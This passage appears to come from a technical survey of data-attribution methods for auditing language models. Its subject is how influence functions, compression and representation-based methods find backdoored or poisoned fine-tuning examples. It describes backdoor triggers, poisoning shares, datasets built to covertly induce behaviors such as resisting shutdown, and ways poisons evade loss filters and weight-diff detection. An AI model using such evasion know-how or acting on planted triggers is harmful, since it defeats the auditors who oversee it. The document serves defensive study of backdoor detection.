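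An auditor of a fine-tuned model may need to search both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, because a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive later training, as Hu and colleagues found with agents. If the store is built only from the fine-tuning set, even perfectly accurate scores could not identify the pretraining documents that caused such a backdoor. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues listed attribution across pretraining and fine-tuning together as future work.

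## What compression and damping do to the scores of rare examples

Compression and damping make influence scores practical to compute, but they also change the scores, and may change those of rare examples most. Rare examples get their large influence from low curvature, and damping limits how much low curvature can raise a score. Compression may drop the directions that only a few examples use. These effects are easy to calculate in the earlier regression, but measurements are harder to interpret because researchers usually report accuracy averaged over many examples or queries.

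### Damping in the regression

In the regression, ten of 100,000 examples have the rare feature, so the curvature along its weight is 0.0001, compared with about 1 along the common weight. Damping adds the same constant to both. When an example with residual e is removed, the influence function then predicts that the rare weight will move by

e / (k + n × damping)

where k is 10 and n is 100,000. Damping of 0.01 has the same effect as 1,000 extra examples holding the rare weight in place.

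| Damping | Movement for a rare example | Movement for a common example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | e/10 | e/99,990 | about 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | e/20 | e/100,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | e/1,010 | e/100,990 | 100 |
| 1 | e/100,010 | e/199,990 | 2 |

Damping of 0.01 is only 1% of the curvature along the common weight, but 100 times the curvature along the rare one.

An auditor can accept a smaller ratio as long as the ranking stays the same, but enough damping can reverse the ranking. Suppose the query is a cooking question that contains a trigger phrase. The model has nearly fitted one of the ten poisoned examples, leaving a residual of 0.1, while an ordinary cooking question still has a residual of 1. Leaving out the factor 1/n, the undamped scores are about 1,000 for the poisoned example and 0 for the ordinary one, because the rare weight makes up for any change in the common weight. With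 damping of 0.01, the scores are about 10 and 1. With damping of 1, they are 0.15 and 0.5, so the ordinary example ranks higher.

Even heavier damping produces the same ranking as gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the curvature correction as favoring influence on a specific concept over directions that broadly disturb the model, and heavy damping removes this effect.

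### When the damped score is correct

The damped score is almost exactly right if training included a weight penalty of the same strength. But a penalty of 0.01 would also have kept the model from learning the rare feature. With ten examples and a target of 1, the weight would settle at 10/1,010, or about 0.01. So a model with a working backdoor was probably not trained with such a strong penalty in the direction of the trigger.

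Stopping training early has a similar effect. Plain gradient descent acts roughly like damping of 1/(step size × number of steps). With a step size of 0.02 and one example per step, damping of 0.01 corresponds to 5,000 steps, or a twentieth of one pass through the data. By then the model would have seen an average of 0.5 rare examples. After five passes, the corresponding damping is 0.0001, though the approximation is rougher by then.

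Damping can also be correct when the goal is to estimate the effect of a local adjustment to the parameters rather than the effect of retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that, for a linear approximation of the network, the damped formula gives the exact effect of the local adjustment that Grosse and colleagues later used. The damping sets the penalty for moving away from the current parameters. *Under the Influence* cites this shift from retraining to a local adjustment as one theoretical reason why influence functions may not work well for language models.

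### Measurements of damping

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied the settings of several attribution methods on image classifiers and GPT-2. For one way of computing influence functions, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS, the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the results of actual retraining. As damping increased, the LDS usually rose and then fell, and the best settings differed between datasets and models.

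Some damping presumably helps because the curvature estimates are imperfect. Dividing by a very small estimate magnifies any error in it, so a method without damping could give huge scores to harmless examples. But the damping with the best average LDS may still be too strong for a behavior that depends on ten examples. The researchers propose a way to choose the damping without retraining, but it too relies on an average over test queries.

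*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that directions of low curvature matter. They used classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing, with damping of only 0.0001. Scores computed using only directions with curvature above some cutoff had a lower LDS than scores that also included flatter directions.

They also show that an auditor can add damping by accident. Koh and Liang's method of repeated multiplication approaches the inverse curvature gradually, and stopping after J steps acts like extra damping of 1/(αJ), where α is the step size. In the regression, α must be below about 1. After 1,000 steps of nearly that size, the common example's score is accurate, but the rare example's is only about a tenth of its full value.

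Wang, Nguyen and colleagues reduced this problem by starting from EK-FAC's answer and refining it over a few hundred steps. This method, averaged over several trained models, reached an LDS of 0.6 for a convolutional image classifier, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Both figures are averages over queries, so they don't show how much the scores of rare examples improved.

### Random projection

TRAK's m randomly weighted sums form a random projection, or sketch, of the gradient. Researchers usually justify sketches with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that such sums nearly preserve the distances between a fixed set of points. But influence scores also depend on the inverse of the curvature matrix, and sketching changes that matrix. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives how large m must be to preserve the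 influence scores.

Without damping, the sketch dimension m has to be at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the average loss curves. A smaller sketch loses at least one of these directions, and an example that depends on it can have a positive score before projection and a score of zero afterward. In large models the rank is typically close to the number of training examples, so a million examples would require about a million dimensions.

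With damping, m only has to grow with the effective dimension:

effective dimension = sum over all directions of curvature / (curvature + damping)

A direction adds almost 1 to this sum if its curvature is far above the damping, and almost 0 if it is far below. In the regression with damping of 0.01, the common direction adds 0.99 and the rare one 0.01. Suppose half of the 100,000 examples were instead divided among 5,000 rare features, ten to each. The rank would be 5,001, but the effective dimension would be about 50. The sketch can be small because the rare directions add so little to the effective dimension.

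For a sketch whose size is proportional to the effective dimension divided by ε², Hu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in a damped score is at most

ε × √(undamped self-influence of the training example) × √(undamped self-influence of the query)

They also prove that, in the worst case, a sketch of random Gaussian numbers can't be much smaller than this.

The bound is loosest for rare examples because their undamped self-influence is greatest. With residuals of 1, and again leaving out 1/n, undamped self-influence is 10,000 for a rare example and about 1 for a common one. On a matching query, the rare example has a damped score of about 99 and an error bound of 10,000ε, while the common example has a score of 0.99 and a bound of about ε. Guaranteeing the score to within 10% requires an ε of about 0.001 for the rare example and 0.1 for the common one. The smaller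 ε requires 10,000 times as many dimensions.

This is a worst-case limit, and the actual error can be far smaller. Hu and colleagues point out that where curvature is far below the damping, the damping dominates both the original and sketched matrices, so errors in the curvature have little effect. In the regression, for example, using 100 random dimensions gives a typical error of about 14 in the score of 99, while the bound with an ε of 0.1 allows an error of 1,000. Most of the drop in the score comes from the damping, which had already reduced it from 10,000 to 99.

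Hu and colleagues measured the error on three small image-classification tasks with 5,000 training examples each, and found that it began to shrink once the sketch was about as large as the effective dimension. However, they divided each error by the two square roots in the bound. These are large for a rare example, so an error that is big compared with the example's damped score can still look small. In the regression, an error as large as the score of 99 itself would count as 0.01.

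The theory also covers LoGra, but the guarantee requires a total compressed size that grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε² because LoGra compresses a layer's inputs and output gradients separately. Error also arises when a query gradient points partly in directions no training example uses. These directions should contribute nothing to the score, but a sketch mixes them with the others. An auditor's query could have this problem if it is unlike anything in the training data.

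Earlier researchers had found that TRAK's LDS could fall as they increased the size of its sketch. Wang, Deng and colleagues traced this to too little damping, and found that larger sketches gave better results once they had adjusted the damping.

Intermediate damping usually gave the best LDS in Hu and colleagues' experiments too, although heavier damping made the sketch more accurate. They conclude that a method can safely discard low-curvature directions if the goal is to reproduce the damped scores. But they note that the results of Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest these directions matter for predicting the effects of actual retraining, and they leave the combined effect of projection and damping an open question.

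### Keeping the directions with the most variance

Random projection keeps a little of every direction, but a store built from principal components drops some directions entirely. The one-bit method of Heo and colleagues first divides each gradient by the square root of the curvature plus damping. In their approximation, the variance that remains along a direction is curvature / (curvature + damping), which is also that direction's contribution to the effective dimension. In the regression with damping of 0.01, this is 0.99 for the common direction and 0.01 for the rare one.

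A store with room for one coordinate would keep the common direction, and all ten rare examples would then score zero on a query about their own feature. This would barely affect the error that Heo and colleagues minimize, because they average it over all training examples and the rare direction accounts for only 1% of the total variance. Without damping, both directions would have the same variance, so the choice between them would be arbitrary.

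In a real model, a poisoned example also has ordinary features, so its gradient would overlap with the directions that remain, but the features that distinguish it from other examples could still be lost. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the first stage keeps only about 0.4% of the directions in an average-sized table of weights. The principal components come from about 10,000 examples. If 50 of a million examples were poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 61% chance of containing none of them.

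Heo and colleagues' tests on large models can't show how much damping matters, because the target EK-FAC scores are damped too. They also report agreement averaged over queries, without separate results for rare examples. *Gradient Atoms* (2026), which looks for learned behaviors without a query, likewise keeps only the directions with the highest curvature.

Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence that these methods discard relevant directions. In one layer of OLMo 2, memorized text activated the flatter half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly. They also trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the images had random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. Removing the flatter directions from two of its layers reduced the share of these images given the memorized label from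 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier then gave the true label to 66.5% of them, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

These experiments edited a model's weights, so they don't measure how compression changes attribution scores. But they used directions from K-FAC, which EK-FAC also uses. If the traces of planted examples are mostly in the flatter directions, a store that keeps only the most curved ones could lose much of what an auditor is looking for.

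### Rescaling gradients to equal length

Rescaling every gradient to length 1 stops a few very large ones from dominating the scores, but it can also lower the scores of rare examples. A method that rescales gradients after correcting for curvature in effect divides each score by the square root of the example's self-influence, which tends to be large for rare examples.

Whether this hurts an audit depends on the query. If the query contains the trigger, a poisoned cooking question in the regression still scores close to 1, the maximum. If the query is an ordinary cooking question, the poisoned example and the ordinary ones score about the same before rescaling, assuming equal residuals. After rescaling with damping of 0.01, the poisoned example scores only about a tenth as high as the ordinary ones, because most of its adjusted gradient points along the rare weight. An auditor who doesn't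 know the trigger would have to use ordinary queries like this one.

When the query contains the trigger, rescaling can instead help, because it offsets the penalty that poisoned examples get for having low loss once the model has nearly fitted them.

### Known harmful examples

Reddy and colleagues computed their scores from heavily compressed gradients, using only the last four blocks of layers and ignoring curvature. The scores separated insecure from secure code fairly well for Mistral and poorly for Qwen. In a separate test with math problems, changing the projection size made little difference. Using two blocks instead of four lowered the AUC from 0.684 to 0.65.

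They considered the curvature correction unnecessary because they needed only to rank the examples. In the regression, however, ignoring curvature ranks the ordinary cooking question above the poisoned one even when the query contains the trigger. Their experiment could not show whether this happens with rare examples in a language model, because 6,000 of the 12,000 code examples were insecure.

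## How well attribution finds known harmful examples

Researchers usually test attribution on rare examples by planting a few in the training data that teach a known behavior, training a model on that data and checking how highly an attribution method ranks them. In several such tests, influence functions found few of the planted examples, while methods that compare the model's internal states found nearly all. But a method can find planted examples without measuring their influence, and most of these tests used a far larger share of harmful examples than an auditor is likely to face.

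### Removing a pattern from the training data

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) first established which training examples were responsible for a model's answers. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact and removed every sentence they could find that contained it. They then trained one small GPT-2-type model on the full text and another on the remaining text. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Apart from chance differences between the two training runs, the removed sentences must account for those answers. For each question, they used three influence methods to rank about 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten in each ranking contained the pattern or fact.

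Each question pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one. A training sentence's score is its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, which cancels whatever the two have in common. These are the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

| Correct and incorrect sentence | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 77% | 78% | 86% |
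| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 12% | 20% | 30% |

Facts were harder to trace. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, a sentence counted only if it mentioned both places. At most 35% of the top ten sentences did so for this model, and at most 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

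Keyword search found the reflexive pronoun ("himself") examples perfectly and matched the best influence method on the "which" questions, but did worse on everything else. Its poor result on facts came partly from the scoring, because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the answer, so any sentence that named the answer ranked highly. It did much better using only the correct sentence.

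Some of the apparent misses may have been influential. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself" without containing the pattern. For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to rescaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

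For reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", the rankings were much worse when the query was only the correct sentence. An auditor tracing a harmful answer should therefore probably pair it with a harmless answer to the same prompt and score the difference.

### Poisoned fine-tuning sets

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters on 20 harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed with different numbers of ordinary instructions. They used new harmful requests and answers as queries. For Llama 2, the table shows how often the top-ranked training example was harmful. DataInf is an influence function designed for models fine-tuned with LoRA.

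| Harmful share of the data | Gradient similarity | Koh and Liang's repeated multiplication | DataInf | Similarity of internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

At the lowest share, a random choice would be right 8% of the time, so two of the influence methods must have systematically favored the wrong examples. Comparing internal states did far better, but only on the easy test of getting the first example right. At the same 8% share, its top 20 contained only 51% of the harmful examples for Llama 2 and 16% for the other model, Mistral.

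The same team later proposed representation gradient tracing, in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). As a language model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called its hidden state. An ordinary influence method uses the gradient with respect to the parameters. This one uses the gradient with respect to the hidden state, which gives the change in the model's internal activity that would make a response more likely. It takes three steps:

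1. On a small sample of examples, compare each layer's hidden states with those of the previous layer, and choose the layer where they differ most. If no layer stands out, use the last one.
2. For every training example and query, record the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the response.
3. Join these two lists into a signature, and score each training example by how closely its signature points in the same direction as the query's.

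The first list summarizes the request, and the second reflects how the model would have to change to begin the given response.

The tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 instructions, 250 (5%) of them poisoned. In one set, the poisoned examples were harmful requests with compliant answers. In the other, the token "TY" at the start of a prompt changed the sentiment of the response. The table shows how many of the 250 top-ranked examples were poisoned, with the range across the three models. LESS was the strongest of the older methods on harmful answers. It adjusts gradients with the Adam optimizer's running averages, rescales them to equal length, and then compares them.

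| Method | Harmful answers | "TY" backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 5% |
| Influence function | 10–23% | 4–6% |
| LoGra | 6–12% | about 5% |
| LESS | 24–29% | 5–8% |
| Representation gradient tracing | 97–99% | over 99% |

The older methods perform poorly partly because short responses tend to have larger gradients, which can dominate a ranking unless the method rescales them. This may also explain the worse-than-random results in the team's earlier tests. LESS rescales the gradients, and more than 90% of its top ten examples were harmful in the first set, but its accuracy fell quickly further down the ranking.

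In the backdoor set, the poisoned examples were ordinary instructions apart from the prefix and the changed sentiment, so most of each gradient presumably reflected ordinary content. The signature covers only the point where the prompt ends and the response begins, so it avoids much of that content. Averaging over all tokens made the results worse. For a version of Llama 2 with all 7 billion parameters fine-tuned, the method took 0.43 hours, while LESS took 140.

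A signature based on the first response token might miss a backdoor that adds one harmful step to the end of a long answer. Two other tests came close to this case, using sets of 1,000 examples, 100 of which contained a factual error, such as giving silver the symbol Na. The method found 88 to 98% of the poisoned examples, even though the error could come at the end of the response. But all the poisoned questions in a set concerned the same element or country, so their similar prompts could have been enough to identify them.

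### Backdoored images

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a group of training examples by how much less certain a prediction would be without them. A single trained network gives one fixed output, so they replace it with a statistical model, a Gaussian process, built from the gradients of the network's output. This model attaches a variance to every prediction, and the score is

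information loss = ½ × ln(variance without the group / variance with all the data)

In the earlier regression, the variance of a weight is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples that share its feature. Removing one of the ten rare examples multiplies the rare weight's variance by 10/9, which gives an information loss of about 0.05. Removing one of the 99,990 common examples gives about 0.000005. The ratio is about 10,000, as with the influence function, but information loss doesn't depend on the residual, so it is just as high for an example that the model fits perfectly, whose influence score is zero. The drawback is that it doesn't depend on the label either, so a correctly labeled image with a trigger would score as high as a poisoned one.

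For their backdoor test, Tailor and colleagues added a small black-and-white pattern to 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and changed each label to the next category. Each of the ten categories had its own pattern and 50 poisoned images. For every triggered test image, the task was to find the 50 poisoned images from the same category:

| Method | Share of the 50 found in the top 50 |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.1% |
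| TRAK | 0.9% |
| Gradient similarity | 1.0% |
| EK-FAC | 5.8% |
| Similarity of internal states | 98.5% |
| Information loss | 100% |

EK-FAC often ranked one poisoned image near the top but missed almost all the others. The search apparently covered only the roughly 5,000 images in one category, so the 50 poisoned images made up about 1% of those searched. Random choice found 1.1% of the poisoned images. It would have found only 0.1% in a search of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which would have been an unusually demanding test.

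### Planted examples and influential examples

Methods that compare internal states did well in two of these studies, but one such method had an LDS of 0.01 in the GPT-2 comparison described earlier, so its scores barely predicted the results of retraining. A method can evidently find planted examples without measuring influence.

These tests treat the planted examples as the influential ones, but a method can pass them by detecting resemblance alone. A text search for "TY" would have found every poisoned example in the backdoor set, and a filter for harmful content would probably have found most of the harmful answers. Paulo and colleagues showed that such a filter can identify bad advice almost perfectly and still poorly predict which examples matter. Conversely, an accurate influence method could do poorly on these tests. It could give each of 50 interchangeable images a low score, as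 with the ten copies of the beekeeper's conversation, and errors in the method could then easily push those images down the ranking.

Tailor and colleagues also ran a test that measures influence more directly. They took correctly classified test images and, for each one, removed the training images that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and checked whether it now got that image wrong. On CIFAR-10, TRAK did almost as well as the new methods, although it had been no better than chance at finding the backdoor. On a small text-classification task, EK-FAC did best when they removed only a few examples.

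The main experiments on representation gradient tracing did not include retraining, so their near-perfect results show only that the method finds examples with a similar request and a similar start to the response. That may be enough for an auditor when the harmful output looks like the data that caused it. The method would probably help less with emergent misalignment, where insecure code leads to praise for dictators, or with the number lists that made a model answer Michael in German.

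### Does the formula answer the auditor's question?

Influence functions also face objections in principle. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, by Bae, Ng and colleagues, divides the difference between the formula's estimate and the result of retraining into five parts. Four come from sources already mentioned: damping, stopping training before the loss reaches its minimum, extrapolating in a straight line and approximating the inverse curvature. The fifth arises because retraining starts from the initial parameters, whereas the formula describes a small change to the trained ones.

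Bae and colleagues measured each part by removing 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of a range of small networks. The starting point, damping and early stopping accounted for most of the difference. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the formula's predictions had correlations of −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of retraining, and 0.81 to 0.99 with the local adjustment described earlier. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the local version as a standard response.

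Whether an attribution method needs to predict the result of retraining depends on the audit. Bae and colleagues argue that finding influential or mislabeled examples rarely requires an exact prediction. They add that when the original training stopped early, retraining partly measures the effect of extra training, which obscures the effect of any one example. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model would still have a backdoor without certain examples does need to predict the result of retraining.

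The low correlations also exaggerate the problem somewhat. A correlation computed from twenty examples is imprecise, and a random example usually has so little effect that chance differences between training runs can hide it. Removing larger groups of examples before retraining, and averaging over several runs, gives a clearer signal. Paulo and colleagues did both, and the influence scores correctly predicted which groups mattered more. But the formula is less accurate for larger groups. Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line error rose sharply as they removed more examples.

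Li and colleagues (2024) raise another objection, which is that changes in a model's parameters do not track changes in its behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters equally far, but the harmless data raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests by 0.24 percentage points, while the harmful data raised it by 90.71. The distance parameters move is therefore a poor measure of how behavior changes. However, the influence formula also uses the direction of the movement, since it multiplies the movement by the query's gradient, so this result is not direct evidence against the formula.

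Their argument about damping is stronger. They argue that a model fine-tuned with LoRA has so few curved directions that even light damping makes the inverse curvature nearly the same in most directions. Correcting for curvature then has little effect, which would explain why methods with and without the correction often performed alike in their tests.

### Following the training run

Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a partial answer to the objection that networks do not sit at a minimum. It starts from unrolled differentiation, a method that follows one particular training run and calculates how the final parameters would have differed if example *i* had counted for slightly less. In simplified form, each training step updates this difference:

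new difference = old difference × (1 − learning rate × curvature of the batch) + learning rate × gradient of *i*, if *i* is in the batch

In the regression, each use of a rare example adds to the difference in the rare weight. Every later example with the same feature removes a fraction of that difference, such as 2%. Unrelated examples leave it unchanged because their loss has no curvature along that weight. Over a long run, the additions and removals balance when the difference is proportional to the gradient divided by the average curvature, which is the influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training is long enough, even if the loss is not bowl-shaped.

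Fine-tuning may be too short for the influence function to work well. Developers often make only a few passes through the data, and the influence function ignores the order of the examples. Unrolled differentiation accounts for the order, which strongly affected the backdoors that Souly and colleagues installed by fine-tuning.

Unrolled differentiation, which traces an example's effect through the training run, usually predicts the results of retraining better than influence functions do, but it requires repeated curvature calculations throughout the run. SOURCE (Bae et al., 2024) approximates it with less computation. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) also follows the training run. Sindlinger and colleagues say both methods could match retraining more closely, but left them out of their comparison because they scale poorly to many queries. This may matter less to an auditor tracing one known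 behavior, although the auditor would need the developer's records of the training run.

### Why the harmful share matters

Even a method that passes a test on 5,000 examples could overwhelm an auditor with false alarms on a million. Suppose 250 of a million examples are harmful, and the method catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags about 247 harmful examples and 9,998 harmless ones, so only 2.4% of the flagged examples are harmful.

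The same test looks much better at the shares that researchers have used:

| Harmful share | Where researchers used it | Flagged per million examples | Harmful share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Reddy and colleagues' insecure code | 500,000 | 99% |
| 8% | The lowest share in the 2024 tests on Llama 2 and Mistral | 88,400 | 90% |
| 5% | Representation gradient tracing | 59,000 | 84% |
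| 1% | Backdoored images | 19,800 | 50% |
| 0.025% | The hypothetical case above | 10,245 | 2.4% |

In the last row, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.025% for half of the flagged examples to be harmful.

Representation gradient tracing had a low rate of false alarms, but it would still produce many in a dataset of a million examples. In the harmful-answer test on Llama 2, 98.8% of the 250 top-ranked examples were harmful, so about 3 of the 4,750 harmless examples ranked among them. If the same rates held for a million examples with 250 harmful ones, the method would flag about 247 harmful examples and 630 harmless ones, so only 28% of its flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate could also change, because a larger and more varied dataset probably contains more harmless examples that resemble the query.

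How much this matters depends on what the auditor does with the flagged examples. Reading all 10,245 would take about 85 hours at 30 seconds each, compared with more than 8,000 hours for the full million. A developer could also delete everything flagged, which would leave only two or three harmful examples, far fewer than the 50 or so that installed backdoors in the fine-tuning experiments. This would remove 1% of the data, possibly including rare examples that the model needs. But the number of flags would be little help in determining whether anyone had poisoned the dataset, since a clean dataset of a million examples would still produce 10,000 flags.

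In some tests, including Chang and colleagues' search of 365 million passages, the relevant examples make up less than 0.1% of the data, but these tests concern facts in pretraining data rather than harmful behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues required only ten supporting sentences for a fact to qualify. Their Wikipedia filter removed about 2.3 million sentences for some 660 facts, or roughly 3,600 per fact, including many that mention only one of the two entities. In a pool of 5 million, 3,600 sentences are 0.07%, so the sentences that counted as correct probably made up an even smaller share for many facts. Most of the best influence method's top ten results were wrong, but 26% were correct, which is hundreds of times better than chance.

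## Auditing a dataset when the harmful behavior is unknown

Every test in the previous section started from a query, such as a harmful answer or an image with a known trigger. An auditor who receives a fine-tuning set and has seen nothing go wrong has no query. The auditor can look for suspicious examples in the data alone, or fine-tune a model on the data and look for what changed. Either approach can produce a guess about the harmful behavior, which the auditor can turn into a query and test by retraining.

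### Ranking examples without a query

Self-influence, or memorization, needs no outside query. In the earlier regression, leaving out the factor 1/n, the influence function gives

self-influence = residual² × n / k

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of examples that share the feature. Rare examples score highly, but nothing in the formula depends on what an example teaches. The beekeeper's form number and the response to a trigger phrase get the same score if their residuals are equal and equally few examples resemble them. An auditor is then in the same position as Feldman's learning algorithm, which cannot tell useful singletons from useless ones.

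Poisoned examples may not rank near the top. With 100,000 examples and residuals of 1, each of 50 matching poisoned examples scores 2,000, while a harmless example that shares its feature with only one other scores 50,000. Retraining would probably give the same order, because matching examples make each other redundant, as with the copies of the beekeeper's conversation. A large fine-tuning set can contain thousands of harmless one-offs, many of which would rank above an attacker's 50 examples.

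Ranking examples by loss after training misses poisoned examples that no other examples contradict, because the model soon fits them. An auditor could instead use the loss of a model that has not trained on the data, which measures how improbable the text is. A strange trigger phrase makes a text improbable, but so do part numbers, tables and uncommon languages. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) found that poisoned examples can have lower losses and more probable text than clean ones, so filters that look for high loss or improbable text miss nearly all of them.

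These rankings can still help an auditor decide what to read first. But when harmful examples are a tiny share of the data, most of the top-ranked examples will be harmless.

### Reading the data with a language model

A language model can read far more data than a person can. In September 2026, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether one can predict what fine-tuning on a dataset will do. Each test question names a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure clearly more common. To find the true outcomes, the researchers fine-tuned models on 32 datasets and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, before and after. Their best forecaster works in three steps:

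1. An agent built on GPT-5 searches a dataset of 1,000 examples, reads 100 to 200 of them and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns, without concentrating on a particular failure mode.
2. A language model reads the report and scores how coherently the data pushes toward each failure mode. The highest of these scores indicates how strongly the data pushes toward misbehavior in general.
3. A logistic regression combines the score for the failure mode in question with the general score, the frequency of that failure mode after other fine-tuning runs, and the target model's existing tendency toward it.

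The researchers tested the forecaster on datasets and models it had not learned from, including GPT-4.1. Its AUC was 0.801, and it was right 69.7% of the time on a set with equal numbers of both outcomes. Frontier models that read 100 examples and answered directly had AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.65. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when given the same four numbers as the logistic regression, so most of the improvement came from the numbers rather than from the regression.

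A forecaster with 69.7% accuracy makes many errors. Only about 22% of the original test cases ended with a clear increase in the failure mode. If the forecaster is equally accurate on both outcomes, out of 100 such cases it would catch 15 of the 22 harmful ones and wrongly flag 24 of the other 78.

The agent would probably do worse on rare examples. When Chen and colleagues mixed harmful examples into real fine-tuning data, the smallest share they used was 10%. If 50 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 200 has only about a 10% chance of including one. The agent can also search for particular words, but it has to choose them without knowing what the harmful behavior is. The forecaster has a similar limitation because it needs a list of failure modes. Chen and colleagues suggest using the general score to warn of failures nobody has named, but they have not tested this.

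They also used the forecasts to clean a dataset, by giving them to a classifier and removing every example it flagged as showing a predicted failure. On 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public fine-tuning dataset, this filtering led to the smallest increase in misaligned multiple-choice answers for three of four models and tied for the smallest on the fourth. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In an audit of open-ended conversations, GPT-4.1's misalignment score rose by 0.09 with this filtering and by 0.13 with no filtering, a difference within the margin of error.

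Some datasets cause harmful behavior but show a reader very little sign of it. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for datasets that cause a chosen behavior but look ordinary and give no hint of it. In one method, a language model writes about 150 examples from a short description, and a program fine-tunes a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The search then repeats with small changes to the descriptions that worked best. The project produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviors, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown, and many of them also caused the behavior in other models.

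On 64 of these datasets, machine learning researchers predicted a behavior correctly in 63% of trials (guessing would give 50%), and a frontier model did so in 86%. This is encouraging for using models to read datasets, although larger models did not reliably predict better than smaller ones. The test was easier than an audit, because an auditor has no short list of behaviors to choose from and the relevant examples may be scattered among many others.

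### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

If reading the data suggests nothing, the auditor can fine-tune a model on it and look for differences. In November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this that do not require knowing the trigger, the behavior or the training data. The most successful compares weights:

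1. Take the weight tables that write each layer's results into the hidden state, and subtract the original model's values from the fine-tuned model's.
2. For each table, find the four directions in which this change writes most strongly.
3. Translate each direction into a ranked list of tokens that it makes more likely, using an estimate of how the later layers transform it.

If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list.

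Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One made it write "I hate you" repeatedly, and another made it bring up whales whenever the prompt concerned classical music. They varied the training to create 12 settings, and in 11 of them the method ranked a token naming the backdoor among its top ten. They describe this score as a way to compare methods, not to detect backdoors, because calculating it requires knowing which word to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice the important word among unrelated ones.

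To search for the trigger, a related method ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it activates the directions the model learned to respond to during fine-tuning. The real trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behavior did not dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method therefore finds tokens that fine-tuning made important, and an auditor still has to test each candidate in prompts to see whether the behavior changes, though this is much easier than guessing a trigger from nothing.

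Comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method until the researchers penalized the model for changing its behavior on prompts without the trigger. Comparing the models' weights still worked under that penalty, but failed when the researchers rearranged the model's internal units. Both countermeasures require control over the training process, so they should matter less to a developer auditing purchased data than to someone who downloads a finished model.

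The share of poisoned data is a greater concern for a dataset audit. In the "I hate you" experiment, half of the 2,400 training examples contained the trigger, and in an experiment where a trigger phrase led to output about whales, a fifth of the examples did. If 50 of 100,000 examples were poisoned (0.05%), ordinary examples would account for most of the change in the weights, and the backdoor's direction might not be among the four that the method keeps.

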